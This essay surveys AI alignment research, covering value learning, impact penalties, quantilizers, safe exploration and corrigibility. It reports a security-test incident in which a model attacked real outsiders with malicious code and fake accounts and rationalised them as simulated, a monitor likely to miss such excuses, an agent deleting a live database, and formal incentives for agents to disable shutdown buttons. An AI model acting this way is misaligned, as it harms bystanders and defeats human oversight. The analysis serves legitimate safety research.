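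But human mistakes are often systematic. If raters tend to prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, the reward model will learn to reward confidence. The comparisons alone don't show whether people like flattery or are fooled by it, so the old ambiguity remains in a milder form.

The companies probably chose RLHF because comparisons are cheap to collect and the method works on large networks. The cooperative game, by contrast, requires the robot to plan under uncertainty about everything a person might want. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who revived the game in *AssistanceZero* (2025), wrote that researchers had explored it only in simple settings because the planning was intractable and people's behaviour was hard to model. They trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person had in mind.

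The other widely used method resembles writing values down. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues gave a language model a short list of principles in plain English, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer. The model answered prompts, criticised each answer using one of the principles, rewrote it, and was trained on the revised answers. It then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human comparisons about harmlessness in the reinforcement learning that followed. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

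Unlike Bostrom's programmer, the people who write such principles can use the word "happiness" without defining it, because the model has already learned its rough meaning from human writing.

### Did MIRI overestimate the difficulty?

By 2023 a chatbot could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concluded that MIRI's researchers should admit that part of alignment had turned out easier than they expected. His argument has roughly five steps:

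1. MIRI's researchers distinguished two tasks. One was to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, and the other was to get an AI to care about maximising it. In a 2017 talk, Soares placed the critical work in both.
2. They expected the first task to be hard because human values are complex. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for his mother to be far from the middle of a building, and she comes flying out instead of being carried to safety.
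3. The function only had to match an ordinary person's judgement. Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements "you would make", not those of an ideal moral thinker.
4. GPT-4 judges outcomes nearly as well as an ordinary person, and people can read and use its judgements. A system that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing.
5. The first task was therefore easier than MIRI had made it sound.

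Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to master language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late to help. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 coming so early. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them, although many readers thought he did.

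Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. The difficulty, he said, is getting the right thing into an AI's preferences, not just its predictions. Complexity matters because a complicated target is harder to hit by luck. He also added a note to his old essay saying that it was about what an AI would have to want or value.

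Another reply from MIRI's side was that a very short program could telephone a stranger and ask what is good, yet nobody thinks telephones solve part of the alignment problem. It is fair to ask Barnett what GPT-4's judgements are good for, but the comparison understates their usefulness. A language model following written principles grades millions of answers during training, which a stranger on the telephone couldn't do.

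Soares's objection was more serious. He agreed that GPT-4 would advise calling an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But he argued that answers to such questions don't identify a goal that stays good when a very capable system pursues it as hard as it can. Such a system told to maximise GPT-4's approval would have reason to look for outcomes that GPT-4 wrongly approves of. Soares doubted that ordinary people could specify a safe goal directly either, but he thought careful people could do it indirectly, by having the system pursue what they would want on reflection. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement.

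Researchers partly meant different things by "human values". The term can mean what people say they value when asked, or what they would conclude they value after ideal reflection. GPT-4 is good evidence that a machine can learn the first, but much weaker evidence that it can learn the second.

The 2014 agenda supports each side on a different point. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that working out the intended goals would not be enough, and that a system must be "deliberately constructed to pursue them". They compared this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but don't give up contraceptives. So MIRI was already distinguishing between knowing the intended goals and caring about them before language models appeared.

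But Soares and Fallenstein also wrote that a training set covering every relevant dimension of human value would be hard to create, for the same reason that values are hard to specify directly. This proved too pessimistic for ordinary cases. Language models learned from text that nobody had compiled to teach values, and they can explain why a smiling doll is not a happy person, so Barnett was right on this point. The sides still disagree about how much of the problem this was. In 2023 Soares estimated that choosing a goal was less than a fifth of the problem, but the agenda had never given a proportion.

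### Knowing better and attacking anyway

A recent incident bears on the gap between knowing what humans value and caring about it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the challenge in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

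In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

During that run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so the run doesn't show that the model knew they were real people outside it. To find out whether it knew, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the challenge.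 They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every replay after all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays, though a system that acted on its own stated judgement would not have needed that prohibition. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when the researchers questioned them separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning suggests it may have realised that the researchers were testing its alignment.

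The incident closely resembles the cancer example. The intended goal was to find the data without harming outsiders, but the model pursued the data at their expense. This fits poorly with what Barnett wrote when he restated his case a year after his post. He said that language models usually carry out instructions as people mean them, and that the old fear of machines rigidly pursuing a badly specified goal was misguided for current models. The incident fits his original claim better, since Mythos 5 could identify which outcome was bad.

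Järviniemi and colleagues think that the pull towards finishing the task probably biased the model's reasoning, but it would go too far to say that the model wanted to harm anyone. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also reached this conclusion more often the further it got with the task.

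A model can know that attacking real people is wrong and still excuse an attack by deciding that its targets aren't real. This weakens the case for using a model's answers as a ready-made value function. A monitor that reads the excuse may also accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company.

All of these experiments involved security challenges, and models may behave differently in other work. In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. This would be a large improvement if training caused it, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers could not tell how much of the difference this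 explains.

### Training data that looks harmless

If a model gets its values from training, developers might hope to control them by checking the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training models to write insecure code without telling the user can also lead them to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Developers could respond by screening out bad examples.

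But a screen that checks examples one at a time could miss a problem with the whole set. Suppose somebody who wanted to misalign a model wrote thousands of short stories for its training. Each story is harmless by itself, but in all of them the hero succeeds by ignoring an inconvenient rule. The screen would pass every story, and the model might still learn that results matter more than rules, depending on how it generalised from all the stories together. The scenes of happy people in the 2014 agenda posed the same difficulty, although each was correctly labelled.

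### Which parts people still work on

Two of the early difficulties were how to define happiness in a programming language and how to attach value labels to parts of a world-model. Researchers no longer need to do either, because people can state what they want in words and rate what the system does.

Inductive value learning became part of ordinary model training. RLHF and written principles are both ways to learn values from examples, and a method that reliably gave models the values their developers intended would also solve the original problem. No such method exists, as Mythos 5 shows. The simple half of operator modelling, inferring preferences from what people do, became part of reward modelling. The other half was to model the operators accurately, including their mistakes. Only a small group of researchers still works on that, using cooperative games.

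Ambiguity identification is largely neglected. It is still relevant, because nobody knows which of the possible lessons a model will draw from screened data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, offers a workable method to build on. It trains a network to find several rules that all fit the training data but disagree about new cases, then uses a few extra labels to choose between them. For example, if every water bird in the training photographs is over water, one rule might rely on the bird and another on the background. A single labelled picture of a duck on land would show which rule is right. Few people have tried to apply this approach to the values of a language model, and RLHF gives developers little reason to try, because it produces a usable score even when the data is ambiguous.

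Even fewer people who train models have taken up normative uncertainty. Philosophers have proposed weighting each moral theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true. Suppose an adviser is 80 per cent sure that a cheap way of farming chickens is harmless and 20 per cent sure that it is a grave wrong. To weigh the savings against the wrong, the adviser needs a common scale for the two moral views, and neither view supplies one. Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude models should remain uncertain between moral views and, by default, act in conventional ways that most people would accept. That is a sensible rule for an assistant whose users can overrule it, but it leaves open what a system should do when conventional morality is in doubt.

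## Side effects, mild optimisation and safe exploration

Some researchers expected a machine's model of human values to be incomplete, so they looked for ways to limit the damage the machine could do where the model had gaps. They wanted a robot that would avoid breaking a vase even if nobody had taught it that people care about vases. MIRI's 2014 agenda called this problem *domesticity*, and its 2016 agenda added *mild optimisation*, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included side effects and safe exploration among its five problems. These problems faded from agendas even though researchers could test ideas about them on the learning systems of the time, which they couldn't do with most of MIRI's other problems.

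### Why "change little" is hard to define

An agent can't leave the physical world unchanged, because its own memory is part of that world. Soares and Fallenstein pointed this out in 2014, and added that an agent's behaviour influences its programmers, who then influence the world in chaotic ways. A designer who wants a low-impact agent therefore has to decide which changes count.

Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent penalised for any difference in the world since it started work would resist all change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing can be dangerous for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the agent describes the world, since a spinning fan can be described as either constant or always changing.

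Another idea was to penalise the agent's control over its surroundings, measured in bits of information. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. But if someone writes down everything the agent does, the measure reaches its maximum even if the agent has little other effect. An agent with this penalty might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

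Even a perfect measure of change would count the changes people want. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that builds a house and then keeps the homeowner out, because someone living there would affect the local economy for years. They suggested exempting the effects of achieving the goal, but this would also exempt the collapse of a badly designed house.

### What an agent can no longer reach

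Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided the problem into two choices. The designer chooses a *baseline*, which is the state of the world to compare the current one with, and a way to measure the difference. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × difference from the baseline

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is more flexible than a ban. An agent that may never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs, but a penalised agent can if the reward is high enough.

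A badly chosen baseline leads to odd behaviour. In one of the team's small games, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the sushi can't be restored once the customer has eaten it. In another game, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted and the vase broke, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the agent is penalised only once for each change.

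To measure the difference, Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*:

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0), summed over all N possible states x

Here *s* is the current state, *b* is the baseline, and R(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives the average loss of access to other states.

One game came from the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each move loses one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short path takes five moves and the long one seven. The paths then earn 45 and 43 points, so an agent without a penalty takes the short one. Suppose also that there are 100 states, and that pushing the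 box into the corner puts 90 of them out of reach, while pushing it to the right puts only 10 out of reach. The penalty is the fraction of states lost, 0.9 or 0.1, multiplied by β. If β is 10, the short path is worth 45 − 9 = 36 and the long one 43 − 1 = 42, so the agent takes the long one.

A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, fails here. Neither push is fully reversible, because an agent that pushes the box back from the right ends up on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore get the maximum penalty of 1, so the short path still scores higher, by 35 to 33. In the team's experiments, this measure led to the unsafe behaviour with every baseline, while relative reachability scored close to the best possible result.

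These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. For each game, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what they really wanted, which a designer in an unfamiliar environment would not have. The method also needed the reachability between every pair of states, which the team acknowledged was impractical beyond gridworlds. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in it.

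### Keeping other goals possible

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured impact by goals instead of states. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. In its 2020 form, the agent's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

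R(s, a) − λ × the average of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| over the other goals *i*

where Q_i is the most reward the agent could expect for goal *i* after that action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent that does nothing could still earn 8, 5 and 6 for three other goals, and an action would change these to 2, 5 and 9. The differences are 6, 0 and 3, so the average is 3.

The action is penalised for improving the agent's prospects on the third goal, as Turner and colleagues intended. An agent that escapes a shutdown can achieve more of almost any goal, so penalising only losses would not discourage escaping.

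The designer doesn't have to know which other goals matter. An agent that breaks factory equipment makes it harder to manufacture many different things, probably including the one the designer really wanted. In small gridworlds, even five random goals were enough for agents to avoid side effects. But one version of the agent still disabled its off switch, because it looked only one step ahead. At that point, an agent that had done nothing would still have had time to disable the switch, so the penalty for disabling it was only 1. The penalty would have been 250 if the comparison had been with an agent that was switched off.

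*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test. Its levels are based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules, so a small disturbance can spread. Ordinary agents did their tasks well but caused large side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents to make grey cells or remove red ones while a hidden score recorded how much they disturbed green ones. The penalty used just one other goal, which a small network generated from what the agent saw while moving at random.

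| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Make grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A crude penalty on any change from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, though it earned less reward. It failed in the last task, where the world changed by itself. The agent wandered about there and usually earned no reward.

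This was progress, because SafeLife has billions of states and the earlier gridworlds had dozens. However, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also applied to the behaviour the agent finally learned, so the agent could still make harmful mistakes while learning.

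### Quantilizers

An agent with an impact penalty still pursues its goal as hard as it can, which may include looking for gaps in the penalty. In one example from Taylor and colleagues, the agent uses every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it. Telling an agent to accept any plan that is good enough doesn't solve this. If it needs a 99.9 per cent chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible.

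In 2015 MIRI announced an alternative by its researcher Jessica Taylor, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what human workers do in the same job. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the best 1 per cent, or some other fraction *q*. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this useful:

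P(quantilizer takes action *a*) ≤ P(trusted distribution takes action *a*) / *q*

Suppose one trusted action in a million causes a million dollars of damage and the rest cause none, so the expected damage is $1 per action. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes the harmful action at most 100 times as often, or once in 10,000 actions, so its expected damage is at most $100 per action. An agent that maximised its score might take the harmful action every time. The designer doesn't need to know which action is harmful, and the bound holds for any kind of damage, provided that no action's damage is negative.

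Finding a distribution that is both safe to sample from and likely to contain a solution is hard, and Taylor and colleagues considered this the main problem with quantilizers. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, *q* has to be one in a billion, and the bound allows a billion times the usual damage. An agent that quantilizes each step separately has a similar problem, because after three steps with *q* at 1 per cent, a particular sequence of actions can be a million times as likely as under the original distribution.

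Carey's experiments gave mixed results. In three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better by the true standard than agents that maximised a flawed score. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations in one task, where a simulated robot had to hop, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task covered by a theoretical guarantee.

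Quantilizers have remained mostly theoretical. A researcher who helped write a proposal for risk-averse AI told a reader of Forethought's newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Yet language-model developers use something similar when they have a model write 100 answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer can't be chosen unless it is among the 100, so no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. RLHF usually also includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits the average change, but an individual answer can still become far more likely. Neither method was meant as a defence against a dangerous agent, and the 100-fold limit offers much protection only if the original model is safe.

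### Learning without disasters

Safe exploration is about harm during training, when even an agent with a perfectly specified objective may try something disastrous. Researchers usually define the problem as maximising reward under a limit on expected cost:

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ *d*

Suppose a delivery robot may average at most 0.1 collisions per trip. A fast route delivers ten parcels with an average of 0.3 collisions, and a slow route delivers eight with 0.05. The robot delivers the most parcels within the limit by taking the fast route on a fifth of its trips, which averages 8.4 parcels and exactly 0.1 collisions per trip. A limit on average harm therefore permits some dangerous trips, which may be acceptable if a collision scratches paint but not if it kills a pedestrian.

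A common way to find such a policy is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowering it otherwise. OpenAI's 2019 benchmark, Safety Gym, compared methods on simulated robots that had to reach targets, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Agents trained without a cost limit earned more reward but also incurred more cost. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2023, when a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, was released.

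Safe exploration methods made progress partly because somebody had already defined the harms to avoid. A collision counter is easy to program, but it doesn't register a broken vase unless the programmer thought of vases. Turner and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an agent trained with such methods can still behave arbitrarily badly if its objective is wrong.

### How the work thinned out

The main impact measures date from 2018 to 2020, and much of what followed reviewed or reinterpreted them. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) surveyed the baselines and measures. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, made AUP part of a larger study of why agents seek power. *Low impact agency* (2023), another review, treated relative reachability and AUP as versions of one formula, as Krakovna and colleagues had already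 done.

Turner also came to doubt a premise behind this kind of work. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 post, he argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it and doesn't necessarily become the trained agent's goal. He was writing about reinforcement learning in general and did not say that AUP had failed. But if he is right, an agent trained with an impact penalty may learn only habits that kept the penalty low in training, rather than the goal of having a low impact.

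The researchers had never claimed to have solved the problem. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that avoiding the bad behaviours in their games was "a bare minimum", and called for measures that could work outside gridworlds. Turner's SafeLife experiments went some way towards this, but the method still needed someone to set λ and offered no guarantee about how often an agent would cause harm. This suggests that the work had stalled, though growing interest in language models probably made it easier for researchers to leave.

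### Did language models make the problem go away?

Language models made the side-effects problem seem solved, though it may not have been. A model asked to free up space on a computer doesn't need a formula to rank family photographs above temporary files. Chatbots also had little opportunity to break anything, and language models learned mostly from text instead of by trial and error in the physical world.

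In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues considered whether an agent could learn to avoid side effects from human feedback. They were unsure how well the agent would learn a general rule, and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. Language models have since learned far more about what people want than those researchers could assume. But the problem requires only an agent that can damage its surroundings and an objective that leaves something out, and the agents of 2025 and 2026 meet both conditions.

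In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, after he had told it not to change anything. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test of agents on business software, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre) and could not undo the deletion. The paper called for research on preventing such side effects without taking tools away from the agent. In the July 2026 security test, a model attacked people who had nothing to do with its task.

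*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents finish a programming task but do some harm along the way. In one task, the user wants a program that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again if it runs twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to touch. Across 150 such tasks, leading agents did what the user wanted 95 per cent of the time, but did so without the harm in question only 37 per cent of the time.

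Chen and colleagues reworded ordinary tasks until a weaker agent did harm, and kept only the tasks where this worked, so the second figure is not the rate in ordinary use. But the requests were harmless, and stronger agents often made the same mistakes, so greater ability alone had not removed the problem. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed most of the damage.

Sycophancy can also lead agents to do damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when falsely accused of a mistake. Some damaged correct work, sometimes even after recognising the evidence that it was correct.

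Safe exploration also became a problem again, because companies now train agents by letting them attempt long tasks with real tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access during training.

Methods like those tested in Safety Gym let an agent make mistakes and gradually teach it to make fewer. A developer can instead contain the agent so its mistakes can't damage anything valuable. Containment makes more sense when one mistake could be serious and nobody can list all the possible harms. But it works only as long as the agent doesn't find a way out, and it can't protect a customer's files from an agent that needs access to them to do its job.

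### A partial return to the old measures

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted AUP to language-model agents. The agent proposes several actions, and a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, scores each one. The penalty depends on how far these scores differ from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. This avoids having to calculate what the agent could achieve for every other goal, which would be infeasible on a company's computer network. The strength of the penalty automatically rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, much as in safe exploration. In tests on programming tasks and story-based games, the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target.

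The guarantee covers only the average over time. With a target of 1 per cent, an agent that takes 10,000 actions may cause about 100 violations, and the penalty increases only after the damage. This is reasonable for bad edits that someone can reverse, but AUP's original purpose was to prevent irreversible damage.

A few researchers still work on mild optimisation, such as Jobst Heitzig, whose project on LessWrong aims for AI that "satisfies without overdoing it". Ordinary training now includes part of the idea, because developers keep their models close to a trusted starting point for practical reasons. Safe exploration remains a problem in robotics and now also arises in training language-model agents.

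Work on a general impact measure stalled around 2020, but it would be easier now. Relative reachability was impractical in the physical world because nobody could list the world's possible states. On a computer, a program can record every file and permission before an agent acts, check afterwards which ones it could restore, and penalise the agent for the rest. This penalty would cover a deleted virtual machine but not a leaked secret or an insulting email. Researchers could use benchmarks like *VeriHarm-Bench* to test whether it works better than relying on the model's own judgement.

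## Corrigibility, a problem that returned

A person who notices an agent deleting the wrong files can limit the damage by switching it off, if the agent lets them. Researchers at MIRI doubted that a capable agent would, and released the first paper on corrigibility in October 2014. All six lists from 2014 to 2018 included the problem, but the companies' 2023 plans had no heading for it. Unlike logical uncertainty, corrigibility has since revived. Researchers have produced new theorems and experiments on it, and at least one developer has drafted rules about it.

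In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to correct it and doesn't deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault, and any agents it builds should be corrigible too. The researchers considered failure on this point enough reason to give up on a project.

The difficulty comes from modelling an agent as a maximiser of expected utility. Whatever its goal, such an agent can usually achieve more of it by staying on. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival.

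### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues reduced the question to one small enough to formalise. They gave an agent a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that meets five demands:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
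5. It otherwise pursues its normal goal.

If an agent were penalized for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button, it would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared these penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent that never searches for such loopholes, even if the search would fail.

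Another idea is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose a robot's work is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. The robot can expect 7 if it leaves the button alone. Disabling the button reduces its total by 1 but guarantees that it can finish the work, so it gets 9 and chooses to disable it. With a reward of 20 for shutting down, the robot would press the button itself or behave alarmingly until somebody else did. With a reward of exactly 10, it would gain nothing by interfering.

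The right reward changes as the robot's prospects change. *Utility indifference*, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, therefore recalculates it for each action *a*:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, *a*] − E[U_S | pressed, *a*]

Here U_N scores the normal goal and U_S scores shutting down properly. The correction f(a) makes pressing the button and not pressing it equally valuable to the agent on average. Once somebody presses the button, the correction is fixed, so the agent can improve its score only by shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that their version of this agent will not accept even a small loss merely to change the chance of a press.

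The agent can still find reasons to interfere with its shutdown button. In one example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case would be worth 10, and the correction would raise the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent without access to its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would shut it down.

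The formula also fails the fourth demand. Suppose an agent is writing software for construction machinery, and leaving out the emergency stop would save it 1 unit of work. With the stop, the normal goal is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 0. Without it, the normal goal is worth 11, but a shutdown is worth −1,000 because the machines keep running. The correction rises from 10 to 1,011 to compensate, so whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent values the plan without the stop at 11 and the plan with it at 10. It therefore leaves out the stop.

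Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might stop the gambling, but they saw no easy way to fix the missing emergency stop. They called the problem "wide-open" and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports this suspicion by proving that no single reward function can meet all five demands across a broad class of environments, including those where the agent can tamper with its own reward.

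### Interruptions and off switches

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong approached the problem by studying how interruptions affect what an agent learns. A robot that people often interrupt may learn to avoid the places where they interrupt it. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 6 indoors or 10 in the yard, but its operator calls it back from the yard half the time, leaving it with nothing. An algorithm that learns from what the robot actually did will value the yard at 5, so the robot will stay indoors.

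*Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, values a situation by the best action available in it, even if the operator makes the robot do something else. It therefore still values the yard at 10, and the robot doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong suggested training agents with Q-learning or a modified version of another algorithm, SARSA, as Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) recount in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. This works as long as the algorithm treats interruptions as separate from the task. An agent that planned with a world model that included its operator could still work out that it would achieve more if the operator stayed away.

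Later that year, in *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch working. The robot's goal is to satisfy its human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can carry out a plan without asking, propose the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

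Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A rational human would allow the plan only if it were good, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 on average. The robot gains by waiting because it learns something about its goal from the human's decision.

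This incentive disappears once the robot is sure of its goal. If it knows the plan is worth 10, waiting can't improve on acting. If it also thinks the human has a 5 per cent chance of stopping a good plan by mistake, waiting is worth only 9.5, so it bypasses the switch. The unsure robot would still wait even if the human made the wrong choice up to 40 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that deferring is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also pointed out that a robot could know exactly what people want and still lack a fact about the world that they know.

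*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an overly uncertain robot will defer readily but be too inefficient to be useful.

Soares and colleagues had raised a more serious objection before the game existed, which was that uncertainty protects people only from mistakes the agent considers possible. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would have no doubt about the instruction itself.

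### How far the work thinned out

The best available record of the following years is a footnote in the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) that lists papers on the problem. It lists seven papers from 2015 to 2017 and only three from 2018 to 2022, and at least one of those three was about why agents seek power in general. References in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) and in Cullen and colleagues' paper add one work from the earlier period and five from the later one.

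The lists contain eight entries for the first three years and eight for the next five, a fall from about 2.7 a year to 1.6. They are selective, so a few omissions could change this result. But AI safety research grew quickly over the same period, so corrigibility's share of it probably fell by more than the yearly rate did. Work on corrigibility still continued, and Critch and Krueger included it in their 2020 agenda.

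### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley took up the problem in 2023. His 2024 paper proves three theorems about agents that satisfy some reasonable-looking conditions:

- An agent that prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one.
- An agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually have one of these preferences.
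- The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later.

The reasoning behind the second theorem suggests a possible solution. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between the two runs in a pair, one extra fact in either would make it prefer that run, so it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want shutdown earlier or later.

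This argument assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences often have gaps. Someone who can't choose between careers as an accountant and a clown will probably still be undecided if the accountant's salary goes up slightly. In a forum post also called *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposed training agents to have such a gap between any two runs of different lengths, while keeping their preferences between runs of the same length.

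He illustrated how such an agent should behave with a choice between leaving the button alone and blocking it. Blocking takes effort, so the agent gets less done, but it makes an early shutdown much less likely:

| | Value if shutdown comes early | Value if shutdown comes late | Chance of early shutdown | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

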